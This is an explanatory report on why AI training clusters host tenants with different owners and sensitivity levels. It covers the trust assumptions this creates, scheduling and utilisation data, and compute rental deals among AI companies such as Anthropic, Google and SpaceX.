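# Why AI training clusters host workloads with different owners and sensitivity levels, and what trust assumptions that creates

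## What is a training cluster, and what can be shared in it?

A training cluster is a group of servers connected by a very fast network, which lets hundreds or thousands of AI chips work on one model together. The operator is the organisation that runs the cluster and has administrative control of it. A workload is any job or service on the cluster, such as a training run, a short experiment, or a finished model answering users. Because the equipment is expensive and one party's work does not always fill it, operators often run workloads for several teams or customers at once. Each team or customer is a tenant. One tenant may be training a model worth a lot of money while another tries out a program from the internet. The risk the second poses to the first depends mostly on which parts of the cluster they share.

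### The parts of a cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used in AI, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Each accelerator has its own fast memory, which during training holds the data being processed and the model weights. The weights are the numbers the model learns, and anyone who has them can run the model.

A node is one server, usually with several accelerators. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a cluster of 100 nodes at the Japanese company SAKURA internet. Each node has eight NVIDIA GPUs, two CPUs, 1.5 terabytes of main memory and about 30 terabytes of local disk for temporary files.

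The accelerators inside a node exchange data over a dedicated link, which in NVIDIA's systems is NVLink. In newer systems NVLink also connects GPUs in different servers. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack puts 72 GPUs on one NVLink network with a combined bandwidth of 260 terabytes a second, and the earlier GB200 and GB300 racks already let nodes share GPU memory. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) describe the whole rack as the new unit of computing and point to similar designs from Google, Amazon and AMD. This complicates any attempt to keep tenants apart, because the fastest and most direct links used to stay inside a single server and in these racks they run between servers.

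Nodes exchange data over the back-end network. Its network cards move data directly into and out of accelerator memory, bypassing the CPU, because a delay anywhere holds up the whole job. The back-end network is still much slower than NVLink. An even split of the rack's 260 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth gives each GPU about 3.6 terabytes a second, whereas a back-end port in NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* runs at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second in each direction.

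The front-end network connects nodes to users, the internet and often storage. A slow management network connects to the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on each server. Administrators can use this controller to monitor the server, turn it off and on, and replace its firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware) without going through the operating system.

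Designs differ in how separate these networks are. SAKURA internet gave storage traffic its own cables and switches. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) advises neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out accelerators, to put storage on the front-end network, which often has capacity to spare. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, storage and management traffic use separate virtual networks on the same physical switches. Networks shown as separate on an operator's diagram may therefore have their own cables, or may share cables and be separated only by labels on the traffic.

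### NIST's four zones

Guo and Tomlinson (2026) sort these parts into four zones in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a public draft (SP 800-239) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft adapts an earlier NIST map for scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone contains the nodes and the fast links between them. The data storage zone contains datasets and saved models. Its tiers include disks inside the nodes, parallel file systems that many nodes can read and write at once, and cheaper object storage for raw data. Users and administrators enter through the access zone, where the cluster checks their identity. Outside datasets also enter through this zone, as do public requests if the cluster serves finished models. The management zone contains the scheduler, which queues jobs and assigns nodes to them, and tools for configuration, monitoring and logging.

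The map is useful here because a tenant can have its part of the computing zone to itself and still share the other three zones with other tenants. Guo and Tomlinson leave out the building, its power and cooling, and the staff, all of which tenants on one site also share.

### An example with three tenants

A training cluster might have 64 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 512 accelerators in all. This is a realistic size, since NVIDIA sells a version of its ready-made cluster, the DGX SuperPOD, in blocks of 64 such nodes. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes racks of eight nodes, so at that density the cluster would fill eight racks.

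A company is training a proprietary model on 32 of the nodes. A hospital is using eight to fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on patient records. A university group is using 16 to run code that its students have downloaded but not read closely. The last eight are free for whoever needs them next.

The company worries most about theft of its weights, and the hospital has legal duties of confidentiality. The university group has little to keep secret, but its code is the most likely to cause problems for the other two. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024), based on long experience of running shared supercomputers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports that nearly every user of such a machine writes code, that programming is not most users' main expertise, and that early versions of their code have no security at all.

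NVIDIA designed the standard SuperPOD for a "single-tenant, multi-user" business, so putting these three tenants on one would go beyond its intended use. Customers who convert it for several tenants do so at their own risk. NVIDIA publishes separate designs for cloud companies that rent to many customers.

### One job, from submission to checkpoint

Suppose the company is training a model with 70 billion weights on 32 nodes, like the job Konishi and colleagues planned their storage for. An engineer connects from the office to a login node, a server without accelerators where users prepare and submit their work. NVIDIA's *Management Servers* lists two login nodes for a whole installation, so the university's students may well be working on the same one. The engineer's code is in a home directory on shared storage. Patel and Nishball explain that clusters are usually set up so that every node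 a user works on can access that directory, and nobody has to copy the code between machines.

The engineer then requests 32 nodes from the scheduler, and the request joins the same queue as the hospital's and the university's. A training job needs all its accelerators at once, so it waits until 32 nodes are free at the same time. Slurm, a common scheduler on such clusters, can also test the nodes before and after each job. These tests matter because one faulty component can leave thousands of GPUs idle, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of Meta's research clusters.

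When the job starts, the nodes fetch their software over the front-end network and read training data from the shared file system. Each accelerator works on its own portion of the task. At every step, the accelerators must combine their results over NVLink inside a node and over the back-end network between nodes. The back-end switches may carry other tenants' traffic at the same time. Meanwhile, the operator's monitoring tools collect temperatures, power draw and usage figures from every node.

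Once an hour the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume after a failure. In the SAKURA internet plan, each checkpoint is several terabytes, and the file system handles about 100 gigabytes a second in total. A three-terabyte checkpoint would take half a minute to save if nobody else were using the storage, and longer if the hospital were loading its records. Because the checkpoint contains the entire model, anyone who can read the file has the weights, even without access to the accelerators.

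Of everything the job touched, only the 32 nodes belonged to the company alone, and those only until the job ended.

### Trust assumptions and isolation boundaries

At each of these steps, the company relied on something outside its control. It needed the login node to keep other users out of its session, the file system to enforce its permissions, and the operator's administrators to leave the checkpoint alone. Each of these is a trust assumption, meaning something that a party needs to be true of another party or component for its own security to hold. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but if it turned out to be false, the company's security would fail.

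An isolation boundary is a mechanism meant to stop one tenant from reading, altering or disrupting another's work. File permissions and virtual machines are examples. NVIDIA lists a separate mechanism for each network: virtual overlays on Ethernet, partition keys on InfiniBand (a type of network common in back-ends), and partitions on NVLink. With a working boundary, the hospital has to trust the boundary and whoever configured it, rather than the university's students.

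Under NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the operator controls everything from the host operating system down to the physical security of the building, and is ultimately responsible for keeping tenants apart. A boundary between two tenants therefore does not by itself protect either of them from the operator.

### Five degrees of sharing

Two tenants share most closely when they use the same accelerator at once. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of how GPU clusters use their chips, describes two NVIDIA methods for this. Multi-Process Service lets several programs run on one GPU at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU divides the chip into fixed hardware partitions, which isolate the programs more strongly. In the example cluster, two students with small experiments might each get part of one chip.

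Tenants can also share a node while using different accelerators. They then share the server's processors, ordinary memory and network cards, and either its operating system or the software that runs its virtual machines. Prout and colleagues note that schedulers place several users' jobs on a node by default, and that if one job exhausts the node's memory, every job there can fail. Lincoln Laboratory has since changed its policy to allow only one user at a time on each compute node. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* describes two tenants on one node as "inherently less secure" than one, and recommends that cloud operators use a single tenant per node where possible.

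A looser arrangement gives each tenant whole nodes on a common network and storage system. The company, the hospital, the university group and most neocloud customers share clusters this way. Patel and Nishball found in 2024 that neocloud customers typically rented entire servers, and that a physical cluster would probably have several customers at once unless one had rented all of it on a long contract. The names operators use can suggest more separation than there is. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster of 58 nodes and 219 GPUs, which the university divides into 12 "virtual clusters" with monthly quotas. A quota limits how much of the cluster a group may use, but does not by itself separate one group's data from another's.

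Tenants can also have separate clusters under one operator or on one site. Each cluster then has its own nodes, back-end network and storage, but the clusters may share administrators, management tools and a power supply. It takes some checking to find out how much they share. The design in NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* allows up to 64 blocks of up to 1,152 GPUs each, and all of them rely on one central block for control servers, high-speed storage and external connections. Two customers in different blocks would share no accelerators but could still store their checkpoints on the same system.

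Finally, tenants can use the same machine one after another, which creates a risk from whatever the earlier tenant leaves behind. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator does not properly clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read remnants of the data. The earlier tenant may also leave malicious code on purpose. Customers who rent bare metal, a whole physical server without a virtual machine layer, normally have full administrator rights. An attacker with those rights could plant code in the firmware that survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disks. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to wipe memory, erase local drives and confirm the state of all firmware before giving a machine to another tenant.

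A single cluster usually combines several of these arrangements. When the company's run ends, some of its 32 nodes may go to the university group, so the two tenants use the same nodes at different times as well as sharing a network. Lincoln Laboratory allows only one user per compute node, but many people use its login nodes at the same time. It is therefore more useful to describe how tenants share each component than how "shared" the whole cluster is.

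### Ownership and sensitivity

A workload's sensitivity level is the harm that would follow if someone read or altered its data, code or model, or made them unavailable. The number of owners on a cluster is a poor guide to it. Two university groups training on public photographs are different owners, but both workloads have low sensitivity. The hospital is a single owner, but it might test a public model on public data alongside its work on patient records. A leak from that test would hurt nobody, but if both workloads ran under the same account, an attacker could still use the test to reach the records.

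Vendors tend to define tenants by ownership. NVIDIA's current SuperPOD supports several teams but not several tenants, because NVIDIA uses "tenant" to mean a whole customer rather than a team within one. By that definition, a cluster has only one tenant even if the hospital's researchers handle patient records on it while an intern runs a downloaded script. The patient records still share the cluster with the intern's script, just as they would with the university's code.

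## Why do teams in one organisation share a cluster?

Teams in one organisation share a cluster so that one team's accelerators don't stand idle while another team queues. Sharing also lets a team run jobs too large for its own equipment, and the organisation needs fewer spare nodes. Separate clusters would lose these benefits, but they would keep sensitive data such as patient records away from other teams' code. How much the organisation gains from sharing depends mainly on how unevenly its teams use accelerators.

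### Uneven demand

Teams tend to need accelerators in bursts. A team might run hundreds of experiments before a deadline, then spend a week studying the results. To illustrate, suppose an organisation has ten teams, and each needs 100 accelerators on average with a standard deviation of 50.

If each team has its own cluster, a cautious planner might size it at the mean plus two standard deviations, or 200 accelerators. The ten clusters then contain 2,000 accelerators, but average demand is 1,000, so half are idle at a typical moment.

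In a pool, one team's busy day can fall on another's quiet day. If the teams' demands are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 50 × √10, or about 158. A pool sized at the mean plus two standard deviations then has about 1,316 accelerators. Average use rises to 76%, and the organisation buys about a third less equipment for the same work.

Demand is rarely independent, though, because teams in one organisation often share working hours and deadlines. If the demands of every pair of teams have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of total demand is 50 × √(10 + 90r). With a correlation of 0.5, this is about 371, so the pool needs about 1,742 accelerators and average use is 57%. With a correlation of 1, all the teams peak together and pooling saves nothing. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many extra accelerators are needed if a sensitive team is taken out of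 the pool.

Data from Alibaba suggest that both correlated demand and steady demand can limit the gain from sharing. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs. Four groups that shared one type of GPU were all busiest between 10:00 and midnight. Their demand was only partly correlated, since one group's fell by 35.7% at weekends while another's showed no such drop. Demand also varied much less than in the example, with one group requesting 74 to 86 GPUs and another 67 to 90. If the standard deviation in the example were 5 instead of 50, separate clusters would need 1,100 accelerators and a shared pool with independent demands would need about 1,032, a saving of only 6%.

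### Jobs that need all their accelerators at once

Uneven demand would favour pooling almost any kind of computer. AI training adds another reason to pool, because a training job needs all its accelerators at once, a rule known as gang scheduling. A team with only 200 accelerators can never run a job that needs 512, but it can in a shared pool of 1,316 if 512 are free at the same time.

It is difficult to get enough accelerators for a large job free at the same moment. The scheduler can hold accelerators idle while it collects enough for the large job, or keep giving them to small jobs and make the large one wait. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromise used by Microsoft's Philly system, which collected GPUs for two or three minutes, released them if it had too few, and tried again two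 minutes later.

A job also runs faster if its nodes are close together on the network. Philly therefore tried to place each job on as few servers as possible, within one group of servers that had fast links. After several failed attempts, it allowed the job's GPUs to be more scattered. For jobs that needed more than eight GPUs, 98% of the recorded delays occurred because the free GPUs were scattered, and only 2% because the team had already used its fair share.

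These delays date from 2017, but the problem persists. At Alibaba in October 2024, tasks that needed eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as tasks that needed one. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version of the problem at Google. A job on Google's TPUs needs chips connected in a particular shape, so a cluster can have enough free chips and still have no place for the job. The scheduler may then have to stop other jobs to make room. It tends to stop medium-sized ones, because restarting very large jobs takes a lot of resources and very small ones will soon finish anyway.

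A larger pool offers more places where a suitable block of nodes might become free. How much it matters that the nodes are close together depends on the network. In tests on the SAKURA internet cluster, Konishi and colleagues compared a 32-node job with a 64-node job spread over two groups of switches. Communication took 16.4% of each training step in the smaller job and 19.3% in the larger one. The increase is modest, and some of it may come from using more nodes.

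### Spare nodes

Since one fault can stop a whole job, a cluster also needs spare nodes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* found that jobs on 1,024 GPUs in Meta's research clusters ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, compared with 47.7 days for jobs on eight GPUs.

Teams that share a cluster can also share spare nodes, so they need fewer in total. The larger of Meta's two clusters had 6.5 failures per thousand nodes per day. Suppose each failure takes a node out of service for one day. The one-day figure is a guess, since at SAKURA internet a restart fixed about half of the faults within minutes, while the few that needed new parts took days or weeks. A team with 25 nodes would then need one spare to be covered about 99% of the time, so ten such teams with separate clusters would need ten spares. If they pooled their 250 nodes, they would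 need about five for the same cover.

### Quotas, borrowing and preemption

Teams will give up their own clusters only if they can count on getting accelerators when they need them. Organisations usually guarantee this with quotas. The simplest way to enforce quotas is to give each team a fixed block of nodes, but this brings back much of the waste that pooling was meant to remove.

*Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) found this waste at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. The company had divided four clusters into 105 fixed blocks and did not lend GPUs between blocks. In the cluster studied most closely, some blocks were more than 90% full and had long queues, while others were usually below 65%. *DeepShare* (2026) found the same waste at a university. Short jobs there waited a median of 47 minutes to start,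 although they ran for a median of under 30 minutes and much of the cluster was idle at night.

Most large operators therefore let teams borrow each other's unused quota. Suppose each team has a quota of 131 of the pool's 1,316 accelerators. Team A is using only 31. Team B has used all of its quota and borrows A's other 100 for an experiment. If A then submits a job that needs 100 accelerators, the scheduler stops B's experiment and returns the 100 accelerators to A. Stopping a running job to make room for another is called preemption. B's experiment goes back to the queue and later resumes from its last checkpoint. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses half an hour of work on average, or 50 accelerator-hours.

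Operators set different limits on when one job can displace another. Philly preempted jobs only when at least 90% of the GPUs were in use. Meta lets every job run for two hours before another can displace it, and ends every job after seven days. At Alibaba, high-priority work such as large training jobs and services for users is never preempted, and lower-priority "spot" tasks use whatever capacity is left.

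The scheduler also has to decide which team to help first when several are short of accelerators. *DeepShare* proposes scoring each team by dividing the number of accelerators it has by its quota or its current demand, whichever is smaller. The team with the lowest score goes first. If team A wants 200 accelerators, has a quota of 131 and is using 100, its score is 100/131, or 0.76. Because the quota caps the demand that counts, a team cannot move up the queue by asking for more than it needs.

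Borrowing works badly if the operator lends too little or too much. Alibaba used to predict each group's demand from its peak in the previous week, which left many GPUs reserved for jobs that were never submitted. Duan and colleagues replayed several months of real jobs in a simulation of 2,296 GPUs. A better forecast cut the average wait for spot tasks from almost three hours to less than ten minutes, and high-priority jobs started as quickly as before.

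Lending too much leads to frequent preemption. Over four weeks in October 2024, Alibaba's scheduler evicted spot tasks in about half of their runs, and in up to 94% during the worst late-morning periods. *GFS* also reports a rate below 10% for the same month, after the company installed a new scheduler. The two figures cannot both describe the whole cluster that month, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

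Preemption also means that one team's failing job can interrupt another team's work. At Meta, a single job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times. Because it had high priority, its restarts preempted other jobs 548 times. On Meta's larger cluster, 16% of the work lost to hardware failures was lost by jobs that had not failed themselves but were preempted by one that had. Nobody in this case was malicious, but a team on a shared cluster still has to trust that other teams' jobs will behave reasonably, or that the scheduler will limit the damage when they do not.

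These schedulers choose nodes by size, position, priority and how disruptive it would be to stop whatever is running there, but not by the sensitivity of the work. Under these rules alone, the intern's script could start on a node that was processing patient records a few minutes earlier.

### Does one large training run fill the cluster?

One objection is that a company training a leading model has nothing to share, because one run occupies the whole cluster. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) provides the best evidence for this. It examined six months of jobs from 2023 on two of Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters. On the newer cluster, which had 2,416 GPUs, pretraining (the long first stage, when a model learns from a broad body of data) made up only 3.2% of jobs but used 94% of the GPU time. The cluster's GPUs were at least 99% busy for at least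 half the time.

Across a whole company, however, the runs that produce released models account for only a small part of research and development computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates their share of that spending at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates have wide margins of error, and some of the experiments may have been large enough to fill a cluster themselves.

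The largest companies also have far more accelerators than one ordinary run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. One million H100s could support dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models can need much more computing power, but a company of this size still has to divide its accelerators among many projects.

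Even when one run fills a cluster, the cluster will not stay full. Konishi and colleagues followed a medical language model project that had about 800 GPUs to itself. From mid-January to early March 2025, the team regularly started large jobs on 17 to 32 nodes, but from mid-February it increasingly ran fine-tuning jobs on three to 16 nodes. It is also hard to predict when a run will end. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of the GPU time, because engineers commonly set a generous maximum length and stop the job once the model is no longer improving. Several hundred GPUs can therefore become free unexpectedly.

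During a run, engineers also need to test intermediate versions of the model. At Shanghai AI Laboratory these tests made up 93% of jobs on the newer cluster but used less than 1% of the GPU time. They ran on capacity left over from the large runs and waited longer than any other kind of job, despite being short and small. So the objection holds for a cluster bought for one run while that run lasts, but not for the months between runs or for a company's equipment as a whole.

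Free accelerators can also be used to serve finished models to users. Demand for serving rises and falls with the number of users, whereas training needs a steadier supply of accelerators. Wongpanich and colleagues describe a Google fleet that handles both, and some schedulers lend idle serving nodes to training jobs. The balance between the two uses also changes over longer periods. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI devoted most of its computing to research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers. A company that can move accelerators between training and serving does not have to predict the split years in advance.

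These totals do not show that training and serving run on the same machines. Shanghai AI Laboratory keeps its serving on a separate cluster. If a company combines them, a system that takes requests from the public shares equipment with unreleased models.

### How busy are shared clusters?

Published figures for "utilisation" range from below 20% to 99%, largely because they measure different things. An accelerator is idle if no job has been assigned to it. It is poorly used if it has been assigned a job but is doing little work, for example while the job loads data. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), a study of 756 GPUs at a university, calls this second state "execution-idle".

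| Source | Cluster and period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Microsoft, thousands of GPUs, 75 days in 2017 | Activity of GPUs that jobs were holding | About 52% |
| Hu and colleagues | SenseTime, 6,416 GPUs, six months in 2020 | Share of GPUs active, by hour of day | 65–90% |
| *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 4,704 GPUs, six months in 2023 | GPU activity, median | 97% and 99% in two clusters |
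| *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* | Meta, 24,000 GPUs, 11 months to 2024 | Cluster utilisation, apparently GPUs held by jobs | 83% and 85% in two clusters |
| Duan and colleagues | Alibaba, 10,365 GPUs, October 2024 | Share of GPUs held by jobs | 63–85%, depending on the chip |
| Konishi and colleagues | SAKURA internet, about 800 GPUs, early 2025 | GPU activity within each job, median | 98% for jobs on 17–32 nodes, 18–23% for jobs on one or two |
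| *DeepShare* | University, 219 GPUs, one week | GPU computing activity, average | 19.8% |

The Microsoft and SenseTime figures are now mainly of historical interest. The average Microsoft job used fewer than two GPUs, while the average job on Shanghai AI Laboratory's newer cluster used about 27. *DeepShare* cites a range of 25–52% for production clusters, but this also seems to rest on old data. The upper end matches Microsoft's 2017 figure, and the paper gives a similar range for an Alibaba platform whose published records date from 2020. *DeepShare*'s own figure of 19.8% is recent, but it comes from one week at one university with fixed monthly quotas, so it is weak evidence about a large AI company.

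The newer studies of large clusters suggest that between a sixth and a third of accelerators have no job at a typical moment, even with pooling. Some of that slack is deliberate. Google leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly, and every operator needs some working nodes in reserve.

Pooling directly reduces idleness but does not make a badly written job run better. Wongpanich and colleagues measure efficiency at Google by multiplying three fractions: the share of time that jobs have all the chips they need, the share of that time spent making progress that is saved, and the jobs' speed relative to the theoretical best. Suppose jobs hold 80% of a cluster's accelerators and keep them busy half of the time, so that 40% of the capacity does useful work. Even perfect pooling would raise that share only to 50%. In Google's fleet the first fraction is already above 95%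 for jobs of every size, so most of the remaining gains must come from better software.

A job can occupy an accelerator without making full use of it. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, one test of a model's programming ability spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data. It spent another 19% checking whether the model's programs worked, which does not need a GPU. The laboratory moved such checks off the GPUs and finished its tests up to 1.8 times as fast. A GPU that looks fully busy may also be running far below its peak speed. In a benchmark on 32 nodes of the SAKURA internet cluster, the GPUs reached only 38% of their theoretical peak.

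The other remedy for poor use is to run two jobs on one accelerator. *DeepShare* found that 41% of the pairs of jobs running at the same time in a university cluster had complementary needs, such as one that computed heavily and one that mostly used memory. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* also found spare capacity on another university's 319 GPUs, where half the jobs used less than 5% of the computing units on average and more than 70% used less than a fifth of the memory.

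Large language models leave much less room for sharing a GPU. On Shanghai AI Laboratory's newer cluster, the median GPU had 60 of its 80 gigabytes of memory in use, and the study concluded that sharing may not suit such work. At Alibaba, 80% of requests in 2020 were for part of a GPU, but by 2024 almost all were for whole GPUs. Putting two tenants on the same GPU therefore saves most on small experiments and little on the large runs that take up most of a big cluster's time.

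## Why do separate companies, even rivals, use the same provider?

Separate companies use the same provider because accelerators are scarce and data centres for them are slow and expensive to build. Companies with more capacity than they can use want to rent it out. These incentives lead even direct competitors to rent from each other. In 2026, Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with theirs. Customers this large often rent whole clusters, so they may share an operator, a site and a supply chain with other tenants without sharing any servers.

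### Why rent instead of build?

A company may need computing capacity sooner than it can build a data centre. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, gives about two years as a typical time to open a new 100-megawatt data centre. SpaceX has built faster, opening the first part of its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days by converting a factory, and the first part of Colossus 2 in 91 days. But even three months is a long wait for a company that has run out of capacity. When Anthropic announced its agreement with SpaceX in May 2026, it expected to have more than 220,000 GPUs within the month, and it raised Claude's usage limits the same day. Capacity from Anthropic's agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom would not start to arrive until 2027.

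Building also takes a lot of money and power. SpaceX's AI division had capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025, about four times its revenue. The company lists power generation among the main limits on AI's growth, and notes that American electricity output grew by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025. SpaceX has an interest in stressing the shortage because it hopes to sell data centres in orbit as the solution, but Google's behaviour suggests that the shortage is real. The Next Web reported that Google was already spending $180 billion a year on infrastructure when it turned to SpaceX for "bridge capacity", because demand for one of its AI products was higher than expected.

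Whether renting is cheaper depends on how long the customer needs the equipment. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, puts the margin that leading AI developers pay the big cloud companies at more than 30%. Suppose equipment costs $70 a month to own and run, whether the provider or the customer owns it, and the provider rents it out for $100 a month. Owning it for five years would cost the customer $4,200, so renting is cheaper if the customer needs it for fewer than 42 of the 60 months. The hospital in the example cluster, which needs 64 accelerators for a few weeks of fine-tuning, should clearly rent. The provider can find other tenants for the rest of the five years.

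Customers pay extra for short commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filings, reports that Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic described this computing as significantly more expensive than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts.

Long computing contracts are cheaper but can outlast a company's need for the capacity. Anthropic's total future commitments came to about $895 billion by November 2026, and its computing agreements last between one and 20 years. Its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would have good reason to rent spare capacity to other companies, provided its contracts allowed it.

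### From one accelerator to a whole building

The smallest customers rent one accelerator by the hour, probably in a server they share with unrelated customers. A customer with more work can rent whole servers, like the tenants in the example cluster. A large AI developer may rent an entire cluster with its own back-end network, or every accelerator in a building.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. Anthropic expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

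A customer that reserves more of the equipment shares it with fewer others, but another company still operates the site. Even in a dedicated building, that company's staff can presumably reach the machines. Tenants in separate buildings may also depend on the same suppliers. If two of them use the same model of server, a flaw in its firmware affects both.

### SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google

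SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026 and owns and operates both Colossus sites. Anthropic rents about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites under agreements described in SpaceX's June prospectus. Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 GPUs at SpaceX facilities in Memphis and nearby Southaven, according to the Memphis Flyer.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged their deal to as much as $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those Anthropic disclosed in October. The Google terms below come from Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

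| Agreement | Monthly price at full capacity | Runs until | When either side can first give notice | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | About August 2026 | 90 days |
| Anthropic, October 2026 terms | About $3.1 billion | 2029 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another | 90 days |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | After 31 December 2026 | 90 days |

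Under the June terms, Anthropic would pay about $3,850 per GPU per month and Google about $8,360. The older chips in Colossus 1 may be one reason for the gap.

The agreements run for about three years, but either side can end them much sooner. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, wrote that the company had asked for the short term. According to the prospectus, SpaceX can move the capacity to its own projects if it needs to, which may be why it wanted a short term. Grok's developers could then take over machines that Anthropic had been using, and Anthropic would need to be sure that none of its data remained on them. Under the contract, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, which gives it a legal claim if SpaceX misuses them but does not physically prevent anyone from copying them.

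Musk also wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg found no such clause in the press release and could not determine whether the contract has one.

Some of SpaceX's other computing agreements do involve sharing data. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to provide GPUs to Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, and got an option to buy it. SpaceX expects data from the use of Cursor's product to improve Grok. Two tenants of the same operator can have very different agreements about what the operator may learn from them.

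### Why did SpaceX have capacity to spare?

Early reports attributed the Anthropic deal to a lack of demand for Grok. Roytburg reported that Grok had not used all of Colossus 1's roughly 220,000 GPUs. Because SpaceX had already paid for the data centre, its main remaining cost was electricity, so even a modest rent would be better than leaving the GPUs idle. Analysts also told Roytburg that SpaceX wanted a prominent AI customer to show investors before its share sale.

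*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives a technical explanation from Bloomberg. SpaceX ran into communication delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and a mix of chip generations, which TechInformed lists as NVIDIA's H100, H200 and GB200.

Both problems matter more for training than for serving users. The chips in a training run work in step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones and a long link can delay them all. When a company serves a finished model, separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic was using Colossus 1 for serving. If so, SpaceX's machines hold the weights of finished Claude models, but not necessarily of models still in training.

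The technical problems Constantin describes are compatible with the idea that SpaceX had surplus capacity, though Constantin presents the two as alternative explanations. A cluster that works poorly for large training runs is of little use to a company whose chatbot has too few users to fill it, but much more useful to a company with more users than it can serve.

### How separate are the tenants at SpaceX?

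Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, so no other customer's jobs should be running on those servers. The tenants are probably closer together at Colossus 2. If Anthropic has about 220,000 of its original 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, the other 105,000 or so must be at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok-5 in June. Google's GPUs may be there too.

Little is public about how SpaceX keeps these workloads apart. The description of the Anthropic agreements in SpaceX's prospectus summary mentions storage and fast networking, but not whether Anthropic has its own, whether Anthropic's GPUs are in separate halls, or which company's administrators control them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include these details either.

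The contracts might answer these questions, but SpaceX did not file them with its prospectus. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked why, SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on the agreements, partly because it could "easily" find other customers for the capacity.

That argument has become harder to make. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November, *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the combined share from Anthropic and Google at more than half. This gives SpaceX a strong commercial reason to protect its tenants' secrets, since a proven theft could cost it much of its income. The incentive does less to deter a dishonest employee or an intruder, who would not bear the loss. It would also weaken if SpaceX came to value a lead for Grok more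 than the rent.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic depends on other rivals besides SpaceX. Its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all have their own AI products. They have also invested in Anthropic and buy access to its models.

Forlini reports two risks that Anthropic disclosed about these suppliers. In a shortage, they could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and computing needs, and use what they learn when competing with the company.

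Better isolation can protect the contents of a customer's work, but it cannot hide an order from the supplier that fills it or make that supplier deliver on time. The supplier has to know how many accelerators the customer wants and when. If the supplier is also a rival, it could infer from a large order that the customer is planning a major training run or expects many more users.

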